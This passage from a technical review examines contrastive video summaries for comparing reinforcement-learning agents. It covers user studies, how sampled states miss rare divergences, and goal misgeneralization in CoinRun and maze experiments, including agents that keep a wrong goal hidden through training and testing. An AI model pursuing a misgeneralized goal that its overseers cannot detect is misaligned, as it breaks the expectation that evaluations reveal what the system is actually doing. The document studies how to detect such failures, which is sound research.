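Simulated alternatives can also test a whole trajectory. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) score each step by multiplying the gap between the best and worst Q-values by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal. They rank trajectories by average score and pick the one with the best outcome from the top of the ranking. At each state along it, a program forbids the original action, forces another, and lets the agent continue.

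In a moon-landing task, the five highest-ranked trajectories earned an average reward of 207, against 117 when the ranking used the Q-value gap alone. Every forced change to the trajectory chosen by the new score lowered the reward, while some changes to the one chosen by the older score raised it. A higher reward after a change suggests that the agent's original choice was a mistake or unlucky. Clifford and colleagues drew their trajectories from all of training, which mixed good and bad runs. For a fully trained agent, most trajectories were nearly equal in quality and the ranking explained less.

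## What people learn from side-by-side comparisons

A developer can simulate branches and calculate scores alone, but a contrastive summary is useful only if the person who watches it ends up with a better idea of the two agents. The claim that it does so has three premises:

- People reason well from contrasts.
- Showing both agents from the same state supplies the contrast.
- The chosen states let viewers judge the agents overall.

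Any of these could be false while the other two are true. Viewers might find two frogs on one screen harder to follow than one, or they might follow both well but learn little about the rest of the game from the situation shown.

Support for the idea that people reason well from contrasts comes mostly from outside computer science. Researchers in this field usually cite Tim Miller's 2019 review of social science research, which found that people tend to explain why one thing happened rather than another. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, add from the same literature that a contrast only makes sense if the event and the alternative have a lot in common. Joint clips, in which both agents start from the same state, meet this condition, but unrelated clips of the two agents usually don't. However, human explanations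 give reasons, while a joint clip shows what each agent did without showing why. The research on human explanation therefore makes it plausible that joint clips help, but only an experiment can show whether they do.

### Picking the better Frogger player

Amitai and Amir tested all three premises at once. They recruited 74 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and randomly assigned each person one type of summary. Participants first had to pass quizzes on the game and on the type of video they would see. They received $3, plus 10 cents for every correct answer.

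Each participant compared three pairs of Frogger agents, drawn from the expert, the half-trained agent and the agent with poor vision, in a random order. For each pair, one group watched a HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent, and the other group watched the two joint videos that DISAGREEMENTS produces. Participants could pause and replay the videos as often as they liked before choosing the better player. The correct answer was the agent with the higher average game score.

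The group with joint videos chose correctly more often for every pair:

| Pair | Average scores | Lead of the joint videos, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and poor vision | 110,000 and 55,000 | 49 | 0.000016 |
| Expert and half-trained | 110,000 and 50,000 | 49 | 0.000017 |
| Poor vision and half-trained | 55,000 and 50,000 | 24 | 0.018 |

The leads follow from effect sizes in an earlier version of the paper, where Amitai and Amir give rank-biserial correlations of 0.488, 0.486 and 0.244. When every answer is either right or wrong, this correlation is simply the difference between the two success rates. If $p_J$ is the success rate with joint videos and $p_S$ the rate with separate videos, then

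$$r = p_J(1-p_S) - p_S(1-p_J) = p_J - p_S$$

The first term is the chance that a random viewer of the joint videos is right while a random viewer of the separate videos is wrong, and the second term is the chance of the reverse. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, viewers of the separate videos were right in at most about 51% of the comparisons that involved the expert. Random guessing would have done about as well, even though the expert scored twice as many points as either rival.

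(The paper prints the first two p-values as 1.6 and 1.7 to the power of −5, which would be about 0.1 and 0.07. With 74 participants, a lead of 49 points gives a p-value near 0.00001, so the printed figures must be missing a "× 10".)

### How much of the lead comes from one clip

Some participants explained their choices in writing, and several who had watched separate videos criticized the expert agent. One wrote that it "seems very indecisive" while the other agent appeared to have a plan. Amitai and Amir traced this impression to a single clip in the expert's summary, in which the frog hops back and forth between logs.

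They take this as evidence against separate summaries, and they are partly right, because a viewer who saw the other agent on the same logs could have judged whether the hopping was a mistake or a sensible way to wait. But one unlucky clip also lowered the success rate of the separate videos in both comparisons with the expert. With another random selection of games, HIGHLIGHTS might have picked five clips in which the expert looked decisive. The pair without the expert avoids this problem, and the lead there was about half as large. However, the correct answer for that pair is less certain, because it depends on a gap of 5,000 points between averages of only ten games each.

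With 74 participants, the small p-values are good evidence that other viewers would respond similarly to these clips. They are much weaker evidence about other agents, or about new clips of the same agents, because everyone in a group saw the same videos of the same three agents. The experiment therefore contains only three comparisons, and each agent appears in two of them. A stronger experiment would generate several summaries for each pair of agents and show different ones to different participants.

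### Two changes at once, and perhaps three

The joint videos differed from the separate ones in two ways. They showed states where the agents disagreed instead of states that one agent considered important, and they showed both agents on one screen. Either change could have produced the whole improvement. A full test would need four groups:

| | Separate videos | Both agents on one screen |
|---|---|---|
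| **States important to one agent** | Tested (HIGHLIGHTS) | Not tested |
| **States where the agents disagree** | Not tested | Tested (DISAGREEMENTS) |

The upper-right group would watch each agent's most important states with the other agent's path added. The lower-left group would watch the same disagreement clips as the joint group, but with each agent in its own video. If the lower-left group did as well as the joint group, a developer could show the clips one after another and spare viewers the effort of following two agents at once. Amitai and Amir slowed down the Frogger disagreement videos to reduce this effort, so the groups' videos also differed in speed.

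The joint group also saw more of each agent. Each HIGHLIGHTS video contained five clips of ten states, or 50 states per agent. In the disagreement videos, each agent led in five clips of ten states and appeared as the Disagreer in five more, where it chose its own actions for the last five states. That makes 50 + 25 = 75 states per agent, or 50% more. The researchers reasonably matched the two conditions by number of videos and clips, but part of the improvement could come from the extra footage.

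The result is still useful for choosing which package to use, but people who want to improve one can't tell from the experiment which part to keep.

### What viewers inferred about the Highway agents

In their second experiment, Amitai and Amir gave 45 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, the harder task of identifying what each agent prioritized. Participants watched cars in the Highway simulator, and the developer's rewards determined the correct answers. ClearLane earned rewards for speed and a clear lane ahead, SocialDistance for distance from the nearest cars, and FastRight for speed and driving in the rightmost lane. All three also earned rewards for avoiding collisions.

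Every participant saw both types of summary, in random order, and answered two questions per pair about which trait was more dominant in which agent. Amitai and Amir used only two of the three possible pairs, to avoid tiring people. They left out ClearLane and SocialDistance because both agents value distance. That was understandable, but it excluded the pair for which a contrastive summary ought to be most useful, since separate summaries should work worst for similar agents.

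For FastRight and SocialDistance, people did significantly better with the joint summaries than with the separate ones (p = 0.014). Amitai and Amir attribute most of this difference to a coincidence. All the clips in the separate summary of SocialDistance happened to show it in the rightmost lane, which FastRight prefers, so viewers did badly on one of the two questions.

For ClearLane and FastRight, the joint summaries did worse on one question, though not significantly (p = 0.187). In some of the clips, ClearLane drove faster than FastRight because there was no other vehicle in its lane. Viewers noticed the higher speed but apparently concluded that ClearLane gave less priority to distance, even though the empty lane gave it all the distance it needed.

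The clip would have been informative if a slow car had been ahead, because ClearLane would have had to give up either speed or distance, and its choice would have shown viewers how it weighed the two. In an empty lane it gave up neither. A summary of an agent's preferences therefore needs states in which the agent's aims conflict, and two agents can choose different actions in states without such a conflict. The last-state score doesn't measure these conflicts either, and opposite preferences cancel out in it. In Frogger, all three agents had the same rewards, so there was less to cancel out. This may be one reason the joint summaries did so much better in the first experiment, although the two experiments also differed in the game, the questions and the design.

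Amitai and Amir are a little too generous in concluding that disagreement summaries are at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for conveying differences in behavior. With 45 participants and a p-value of 0.187, disagreement summaries could still be worse for some pairs of agents. On this evidence, neither method is reliably better at revealing preferences.

In both experiments, participants also rated their confidence in their answers and their satisfaction with the summaries. Neither rating differed significantly between the two methods, even though one group in Frogger answered correctly far more often than the other. After the Highway task, most people said the two methods were equally beneficial. The rest more often chose the disagreement summaries as helpful and free of irrelevant material, and HIGHLIGHTS as pleasant to watch.

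### Which situation to show after an update

A later experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of which situations people are shown. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked people to judge whether an update had made an agent better or worse. Developers face this question whenever they retrain an agent, and people tend to assume that an update is an improvement.

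The agent moved around a small board with colored balls, lava tiles and a goal. It gained 4 points for collecting a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for every step. Participants knew these values. Solomon and colleagues had trained six policies in advance, each with different values, so that one might hate lava and another hardly mind it. Each participant then went through five rounds:

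1. The participant watched the current agent play on one board and corrected any action that seemed wrong.
2. The program looked through similar policies among the six and picked the one that agreed most often with all the corrections so far.
3. The participant saw a demonstration of the old and new policies, after a warning that updates can make an agent worse.
4. The participant accepted or rejected the new policy.

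The demonstration depended on the group. After exclusions, 280 of the 308 people recruited remained:

| Group | What participants saw | People |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | A notice that the agent had changed | 69 |
| Feedback board | Both policies on the board where the participant had made corrections | 62 |
| Random board | Both policies on a board drawn at random from a set of 18 | 76 |
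| Most contrasting board | Both policies on the board where their scores differed most | 73 |

The last three groups all saw the two policies side by side from the same starting position, so any difference between these groups must come from the choice of board, not from the joint display. Participants watched both policies play on a board rather than watching a clip of a few steps around a single disagreement.

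The board people see can change whether they accept an update. Suppose, as an invented example, that the new policy takes shortcuts through lava and the old one walks around it. The feedback board has no lava in the way, and the new policy happens to finish ten steps sooner, which is worth 1 point. On another board, saving ten steps means crossing two lava tiles, so the new policy gains 1 point but loses 6 and ends up 5 points behind. Someone who sees only the feedback board will accept an update that they would have rejected on the other board.

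Solomon and colleagues counted a choice as correct overall if the participant picked the policy with the higher average score on the 18 boards. On this measure, the group with the most contrasting board did better than the group with the feedback board (p = 0.003) and the group with a random board (p < 0.0001). The largest reported difference concerned harmful updates:

| | Feedback board | Most contrasting board |
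|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates judged correctly | 42.0% | 72.7% |

The only plausible counts that fit these percentages and the reported test statistic are 29 correct judgments out of 69 and 56 out of 77. People who saw the feedback board therefore accepted 40 of 69 harmful updates, and those who saw the most contrasting board accepted 21 of 77. For helpful updates, the most contrasting board had only a slight advantage.

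Solomon and colleagues also asked the narrower question of which policy scored higher on the feedback board itself. People who had seen that board were right more often than those who had seen the most contrasting one (p = 0.04). For helpful updates, the success rates were 89.8% and 77.7%. The difference is unsurprising, since the first group had watched the games that decided the answer.

Replaying the feedback board can also make an update look better than it is, because the program picked each new policy for agreeing with corrections the participant had made on that board. In the group without a demonstration, where the program installed every update automatically, 74% of the updates raised the score on the feedback board, but only 65% raised the average over all 18 boards.

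That group is a weaker comparison than the other two because its members made no choice. Their "success rate" is the share of updates that were improvements, which is what anyone would get by accepting every update.

### How far the result extends

The p-values for the overall comparisons are probably too small. If each person had given one answer, the test statistic for comparing the most contrasting board with the feedback board could be at most 73 × 62 = 4,526, but the paper reports 24,771. Solomon and colleagues must have treated several judgments by the same person as independent. Someone who accepts every update makes the same mistake repeatedly, and the test counts each repetition as new evidence. This problem affects the result for harmful updates less, because the 77 and 69 judgments are only slightly more than one per person. The gap of 31 percentage points is also large enough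 that a modest correction probably wouldn't remove it.

A more serious limit is how the program chose the most contrasting board. It calculated both policies' scores with the same point values that determined the correct answers. A developer can do this in a game with known rules, but a developer who can calculate the true score on every board can also calculate each policy's average score, and doesn't need to ask anyone which policy is better.

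The method would be useful where a person's real preferences are hard to write down, but there the program would have to rely on an estimate. DISAGREEMENTS uses the agents' Q-values as its estimate, and these can be wrong in the same situations where an agent is flawed. The 72.7% is therefore probably too high for a summary that ranks situations by Q-values. An experiment could measure the drop by adding a group that sees the board with the largest difference in estimated value.

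Even with the true score, the most contrasting board can make the worse policy look better, just as the largest disagreement can. An update that gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 5 on the eighteenth is better on average, but the most contrasting board is the one where it loses. This can't have happened very often in this experiment, or the group with the most contrasting board would have rejected many helpful updates. Six policies are too few to estimate reliably how common it would be elsewhere. The average over 18 boards is also limited, as any average over a fixed pool of test situations is.

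Solomon and colleagues fully trained each of the six policies for its own set of values, so the harmful updates were worse because they pursued the wrong things, such as red balls, and not because they were clumsy. The study is good evidence that people can notice an agent with unwanted priorities when they see it in the right situation and know what the priorities should be. An agent with a perceptual defect might be harder to recognize, because it would often behave normally on boards that did not trigger the defect.

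### Whether people relied on the right agents

After the five rounds, participants chose whether they or the agent would play one more game, with a bonus that depended on the score. This choice measures trust better than a questionnaire does because a bad choice cost them money.

The group with the most contrasting board ended up with the best agents, which averaged 9.77 points over the 18 boards, compared with 9.02 with random boards and 8.11 without demonstrations. People in this group were also more willing to let the agent play than people who saw random boards (p = 0.02). The differences from the other two groups were less certain (p = 0.068 and 0.078). All three tests were one-sided, which makes it easier to reach significance.

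Among people who saw the most contrasting board, those who let the agent play had better agents than those who chose to play themselves (p = 0.006). Solomon and colleagues found no such gap in the other groups. This suggests that the contrasting boards helped people judge whether their own agent was good enough to play for them, rather than just making everyone more trusting.

Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three kinds of demonstration. But when asked whether the demonstration showed how the feedback had changed the agent, people rated the feedback board higher than the most contrasting board (5.06 against 4.55 on average, p = 0.042). The feedback board does show the effect of their corrections most directly, but a designer who relied on what users said was helpful might well choose it and let more harmful updates through.

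### When a contrast makes an explanation harder

Both studies assume that people reason more easily from a contrast than from a full description. Narayanan and colleagues tested this assumption with text instead of video, and the results were not encouraging.

One study used a maze of 20 by 20 squares and two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Participants memorized Alice's simple rule: go up in the lower half of the maze, go down in the upper half, and stay put if something is in the way. Bob's rule was more complicated, and participants saw it as a decision tree, a diagram that leads from one yes-or-no question to the next until it reaches an answer. They then predicted Bob's move from a marked square.

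In a complete tree, every answer was a move, such as "right". In a contrastive tree, some answers were moves and the others were "same as Alice". If $\pi$ is Bob's policy and $\pi_c$ is Alice's, the contrastive explanation is

$$e(s) = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } \pi(s) \neq \pi_c(s) \\ \text{"same as Alice"} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The condition in the top row defines a disagreement state. A contrastive tree therefore describes Bob fully where he and Alice disagree, and refers the reader to Alice's rule everywhere else.

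The trees came in two sizes. Small ones had a depth of three and four or five answers, and large ones had a depth of five and nine or ten answers. Narayanan and colleagues generated random policies until they had some for every combination of sizes, and each participant saw both types of tree. They measured how long people took, how difficult people found each prediction, and whether the prediction was correct:

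| Size of complete tree | Size of contrastive tree | Faster | Felt easier | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No clear difference (p = 0.052) | Complete | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No clear difference | 90% | 80% |
| Large | Small | No clear difference | No clear difference | 84% | 92% |

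None of the differences in accuracy were statistically significant, so the main evidence comes from time and difficulty. When the two trees were the same size or the complete tree was smaller, people did better with the complete tree on at least one of these measures. When the contrastive tree was much smaller, people did about equally well with both. The contrastive tree was not significantly better on any measure, in any combination.

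Narayanan and colleagues suggest that this happens because keeping a second policy in mind while reading about the first takes extra effort. A reader who reaches "same as Alice" in a contrastive tree still has to work out what Alice would do. Forgetting Alice's rule doesn't explain the result, because 98% of participants correctly answered a test question about the rule halfway through.

The study also excluded 36 of its 87 participants because they failed the practice questions twice. The remaining 51 are probably better than average at reading diagrams, and it is hard to guess how the others would have done with either type of tree.

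### What the maze study means for videos

This experiment is evidence against the general belief that people find contrasts easier, but it is weaker evidence against disagreement summaries, which differ from the trees in several ways.

People had to remember Alice's policy, whereas a joint video shows both agents at once, so viewers don't have to rely on recall but do have to follow two moving figures. The task also differed, since predicting Bob's next move requires knowing what he does everywhere, including where he copies Alice. Someone who only has to choose between two agents can ignore the places where they act alike, because these don't affect the choice. Narayanan and colleagues make a similar distinction between their study and the one by Amitai and Amir.

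The most important difference is that the maze had a complete explanation short enough to fit on a screen. A driving agent that observes 90 numbers doesn't have one, so the alternative to a contrastive summary is another incomplete summary. Narayanan and colleagues expect contrastive explanations to do relatively better as complete ones get longer. The bottom row of their results fits this, but they didn't test trees large enough to find out whether it's true.

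The study suggests that if an agent is simple enough for a developer to write down its whole policy in a few lines, people will probably understand it better from those lines than from a list of exceptions to some other policy. It also suggests that a disagreement summary would be a poor tool for someone who has to work with an agent and anticipate its moves. That person also needs to know what the agent does in states where both agents agree, and the summary leaves those states out, except for the few that lead up to each clip.

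### Choosing an agent and spotting a flawed one

The evidence that side-by-side comparisons help people choose between agents is strongest when everyone agrees on what counts as good performance. The Frogger participants wanted the higher score, all three agents had learned from the same rewards, and joint summaries raised the success rate by 24 to 49 percentage points. A developer choosing between two versions of an agent for one task is in much the same position, but should check the average scores first, because in Frogger they would have been enough to identify the better agent without any videos.

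A buyer choosing between a cautious car and a fast one has less evidence to rely on. Of these studies, only the Highway experiment tested disagreement videos for this purpose, and chance contributed a lot to its one significant result. Reward bars and paired paths helped people identify priorities when other researchers tested them on single highway agents, so adding them to a joint clip seems more promising than showing the clip alone. The buyer should also see each car in traffic that forces it to make a trade-off.

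The experiment on policy updates is the most relevant to spotting flaws, and its result is encouraging but far from sufficient. Even in the best condition, where the demonstration was chosen by the true score, people accepted 27% of the harmful updates. Solomon and colleagues recommend showing the feedback board together with the most contrasting board, so that users see both what their corrections did and what else changed, but they did not test this combination.

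None of these studies asked participants to say what was wrong with an agent. In Frogger, people who watched the joint videos chose the expert over the agent with poor vision much more often. They may have chosen the expert because it made more progress, without noticing that the other frog had trouble with cars. One participant explained that the expert was "pushing ahead further". A developer who needs to repair the agent, or an owner who must decide where it is safe to use, would need to know about the cars. An experiment could test whether viewers notice such defects by asking them to predict where each agent will fail next.

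Participants in all of these studies were also members of the public who had spent a short time with a small game. Engineers who work with an agent every day might learn more from the same clips, or might need them less.

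## Why sampled states miss rare divergences

Even a careful viewer can judge only the situations that the clips show. Amitai and Amir simulated ten episodes with each agent in the lead and kept five clips from each set. A rare divergence is a disagreement in states that ordinary runs seldom or never reach. Such a summary can miss it even if both agents' Q-values are accurate.

### Three ways a difference goes unseen

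The simplest way to miss a divergence is for neither agent to reach the state during the sampled runs. Suppose robots A and B would react differently to oil on the warehouse floor, but no simulated episode contains a spill. The program never queries the robots in that situation, and you can't tell from its records that a situation is missing. Liu points out that even the full log of one CartPole agent, with about 98,000 steps, contains no information about states the agent never visited.

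The program can also miss a state that only the Disagreer would reach, more than $h$ steps after the agents diverge. Suppose robot A leads, and there is a damaged ramp in the long aisle, 25 seconds from the junction. With four steps of five seconds each, robot B's branch ends after 20 seconds, before it reaches the ramp. Robot A never enters the aisle, so the program never compares the robots at the ramp, where robot A would cross at full speed and robot B would slow down.

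Finally, the program may find a disagreement but leave it out of the clips because five others score higher.

Swapping the agents' roles fixes only the ramp case. When robot B leads, the run continues to the end of the long aisle, and the program queries robot A at the ramp. The swap also adds ten episodes, which slightly raises the chance of meeting a spill. Swapping does little to help when a disagreement ranks too low, because a state gets the same last-state score whichever agent leads.

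Running more episodes makes a spill more likely to turn up, but it also adds other disagreements that could push the spill out of the top five. The developer can still find it by reading further down the ranking, since the program has already stored the disagreement, but this won't reveal a state that the runs never reached.

### A spill in one episode out of 200

How much a missing state matters depends on what happens there. Suppose a buyer scores both robots by robot A's rewards, and each episode is one delivery. At the junction, which comes up in every episode, robot A earns 1 point more than robot B. In one episode out of 200, there is oil on the floor. Robot B stops in time, while robot A skids into a loaded rack and ends up 300 points behind. Weighting each difference by its frequency, as the performance difference lemma does, gives robot A's average lead per episode:

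$$1 - \frac{300}{200} = -0.5$$

Robot B is therefore better by half a point per episode. But the chance that ten independent episodes contain no spill is $0.995^{10}$, or about 95%. In that case, robot A earns more reward in every clip where the rewards differ, and its average score is exactly 1 point higher. Even if the developer uses ten new episodes when the robots swap roles, the chance that neither set contains a spill is $0.995^{20}$, or about 90%.

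Small samples can also mislead about common situations, as the Highway clips of a car in an empty lane did. A new set of clips might well have corrected that impression, but for the rare divergence here, about 19 out of 20 samples of ten episodes would give the same wrong answer.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one spill, the developer needs enough episodes to bring the chance of seeing none down to 5%:

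$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.995} \approx 597.6$$

That means 598 episodes, about 60 times as many as Amitai and Amir ran with each Leader.

A summary may need only one spill, because a loss of 300 points would rank first if the score reflected it. Comparing averages takes many more episodes. Even in 598 episodes, there is a 20% chance of at most one spill, in which case robot A would have the higher average score. The difference between the robots' scores has a standard deviation of about 21 points per episode, so the developer would need about 7,200 episodes to bring the standard error down to 0.25, half the true difference. A viewer who recognizes how serious the spill is can therefore spot the problem in a clip long before it shows up in the average.

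### What a clean record can rule out

In practice, the developer doesn't know how often spills occur. If an event has probability $p$ in each episode, the chance that $n$ independent episodes all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

After $n$ episodes without the event, the developer can turn this around and ask how large $p$ could still be. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

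$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten episodes, the limit is 26%, so ten clean episodes are compatible with a spill on one in four deliveries. For large $n$, the limit is close to $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. A hundred clean episodes give a limit of about 3%, and a thousand give about 0.3%.

Medical researchers use the same approximation, the rule of three, when no patient in a trial has had a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. With ten episodes it would give a limit of 30%, which is somewhat too high. The rule also gives only an upper limit on the frequency. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using it to assign frequencies to side effects can make some that no trial has observed look more common than they are.

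*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. When comparing two agents, this means counting only the episodes in which the program could have recorded the disagreement. If oil leaks only in the long aisle, the ten episodes led by robot A don't count towards $n$, because robot A never goes there.

The formulas assume that the episodes are independent and drawn from the conditions in which the agent will work. Independence fails if the simulator keeps starting from nearly the same position, as it may have done in the merging experiment. If the 1,000 episodes were really five episodes repeated 200 times each, the limit would be 45% instead of 0.3%. The developer could correct this by varying the starting positions.

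It is harder to be sure that the episodes match the conditions of use. If the simulated warehouse contains no oil, the probability of a spill in testing is zero, so the probability of seeing no spill in $n$ episodes, $(1-0)^n$, is 1 for every $n$. A million clean episodes would give a very low limit, but only for the simulated warehouse.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was at the right end of every training level, next to a wall.

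The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment as its example.

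Suppose a developer compares this agent with one that seeks the coin. In the original levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end are the same event, so two ideal agents with these goals could act identically throughout. Real agents would probably still disagree about when to jump, just as agents with identical rewards disagreed thousands of times in the merging task. A summary would be filled with clips of those jumps, none of which would reveal that the agents have different goals. Generating more levels of the same kind would not help, because the difference appears only when the coin is somewhere other than the end.

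Success rates can understate the failure, because a moved coin often lies on the agent's path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected 59.13% of the coins, but a policy that only moved and jumped to the right at random collected 55.50%. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

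Armstrong and colleagues also trained an agent that collected 71.70% of the coins, with the help of images from the changed levels and one human choice between two possible goals. The algorithm is their own and proprietary, so the improvement needs independent confirmation. Their pictures of the two agents still resemble the clips a good contrastive summary would contain. In the level where the ordinary agent is stuck at the wall, the other agent goes back for the coin.

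Even if the coin is moved, a summary might still leave out the difference. Langosco and colleagues' agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated the value of each state. They compared the estimates for 950 images with and without a visible coin, and the coin made no discernible difference. The estimates were highest near the end wall. A last-state score could therefore reflect a missed coin only through the other agent's values, and the disagreement might rank too low to be included in the five clips.

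The agent's value estimates did not reliably predict its behavior either. They were highest at the end wall, so Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall to see whether it would stay there. It reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, apparently because it had learned to move right.

### Why the wrong goal survives both training and testing

Changing a few training levels can prevent the failure. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin far more reliably. Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, however, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over a fairly large region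 before the agent stopped relying on location.

More recent work tested how rare the informative levels can be. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly by the right one. They prove that standard training can settle on the wrong goal if such levels are rare enough. Suppose rewards are scaled so that an episode earns between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so

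$$J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{wrong goal}} \le \alpha$$

Training rarely finds the best policy. If it stops within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, it could produce the agent with the wrong goal. The proof shows only that this is possible.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With standard training, agents in two of the games pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third game, a share of about 1% was enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues had not tested any share between zero and 2%, so their result may have made the problem look easier to fix than it is in general.

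When distinguishing levels are this rare, training can produce the wrong goal, and comparing agents on a small sample of levels like those in training will probably not reveal it. If 1% of the levels are distinguishing, the probability that ten sampled levels include none of them is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. If the share is 0.1%, the probability is about 99%.

Two agents can acquire different goals even if their most recent training was the same. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes. Twelve agents learned to find a single object, such as a red cross, and the others then went through a second stage with its own target. Brown and Young tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, for 100 episodes per pair. Training had never required a choice between two objects, but the agents'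 preferences were fairly consistent. By scoring each object, the researchers correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. Two agents that finish training on red crosses might therefore behave alike in that task but differently when an object resembling one agent's earlier target appears. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of targets, in very simple mazes, so the strength of this effect elsewhere is unknown.

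It is also hard to guess which feature of a target an agent will follow. Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than color, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. A developer who had tested the agent only with lines of different colors would have missed this.

The problem also arises outside games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent trained on labels that are always correct. The agent may learn to predict the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, so the agent's training performance can't show which one it has learned.

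A developer can sometimes detect a wrong goal before the agent acts on it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy was a readable decision tree. The agent had learned to cross a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task, and tests with the goal and lava in other places confirmed this. Most agents are far too complicated to read this way.

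### Does a rare state matter?

One might object that a divergence too rare to appear in testing is too rare to affect the choice of agent. This is sometimes right, and the sampling formula shows when. If $n$ episodes contain no case of an event, and the event can cost at most $L$ points, its average cost per episode is probably no more than about

$$\frac{3L}{n}$$

Suppose 300 warehouse episodes contain no collision, and a collision deducts 20 points. The average loss from collisions is at most about 0.2 points, which is less than robot A's lead of 1 point at the junction. A buyer who cares only about the average can choose robot A without knowing what causes collisions. But if a collision could deduct 300 points, the limit would be 3 points, and the buyer couldn't yet choose. The buyer would need about 900 episodes without a collision to decide.

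The objection therefore holds only if the possible loss has a known limit. A reward function always assigns some number to an accident, but that number may be far too low. If robot A could seriously injure someone, a penalty of 20 points is a poor measure of how much the buyer could lose.

A low average cost also does little to reassure a developer who wants to find an agent's flaws. Suppose there are 100 kinds of hazard, each appearing in one episode out of 2,000. After 1,000 episodes, the developer would still have missed about 61 kinds on average. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that the combination of individually rare dangerous events and driving situations that vary in many ways is the root of the safety problem for self-driving cars.

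The other requirement is that use resembles testing. In the spill example, the better robot depends on how often spills occur where the buyer works:

| Episodes with a spill | Robot A's average lead | Chance of no spill in ten episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.25 | 98% |
| 1 in 300 | 0 | 97% |
| 1 in 200 | −0.5 | 95% |
| 1 in 50 | −5 | 82% |

A sample of ten episodes would usually look the same in all five warehouses. Even in the warehouse where spills are most common and robot A is worse by 5 points per delivery, about four out of five such samples would contain no spills.

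CoinRun shows that a limit on the loss is not enough by itself. An agent that misses the coin loses at most 10 points, but that is the whole reward for a level. A difference between the agents that never appeared while the coin stayed at the end could decide the comparison once the coin moved. Repeating the old episodes will not produce these new situations, so a developer who expects such changes has to create them deliberately or search for states where the agents diverge.

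## Searching for divergences that ordinary runs do not reach

Searching helps developers find divergences in situations that nobody has thought of. A developer who already suspects that oil on the floor matters can add a spill to the simulator and watch both robots. In a search, a program picks start positions where trouble seems likely, instead of drawing them at random, and uses the results to pick better ones. This can expose a rare divergence far sooner than ordinary runs, but the developer then needs another way to find out how often the situation occurs.

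### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) built a search for the failures of a single agent. They used two simulated tasks: driving a car around a randomly generated track without hitting a wall, and keeping a humanoid from falling. After just under 300,000 training episodes, the median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 1,000 episodes would have a 99% chance of showing no falls.

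At that rate, the finished agent falls too rarely for a program to learn from its falls which start positions are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues used the falls from earlier in training, when the agent was worse. They recorded each start position, the stage of training and whether the agent fell, and trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of a fall. To search, the program draws a batch of ordinary start positions, runs the finished agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeats this until the agent falls.

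The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find one failure, for the median of five agents:

| Task | Random testing | Search with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, this cut the expected time to find a failure from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, replaying the start positions that had led to failures in training. This took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the median humanoid agent, but it never found one in one of the five agents. An agent can learn to handle the exact positions it trained on and still fail from others.

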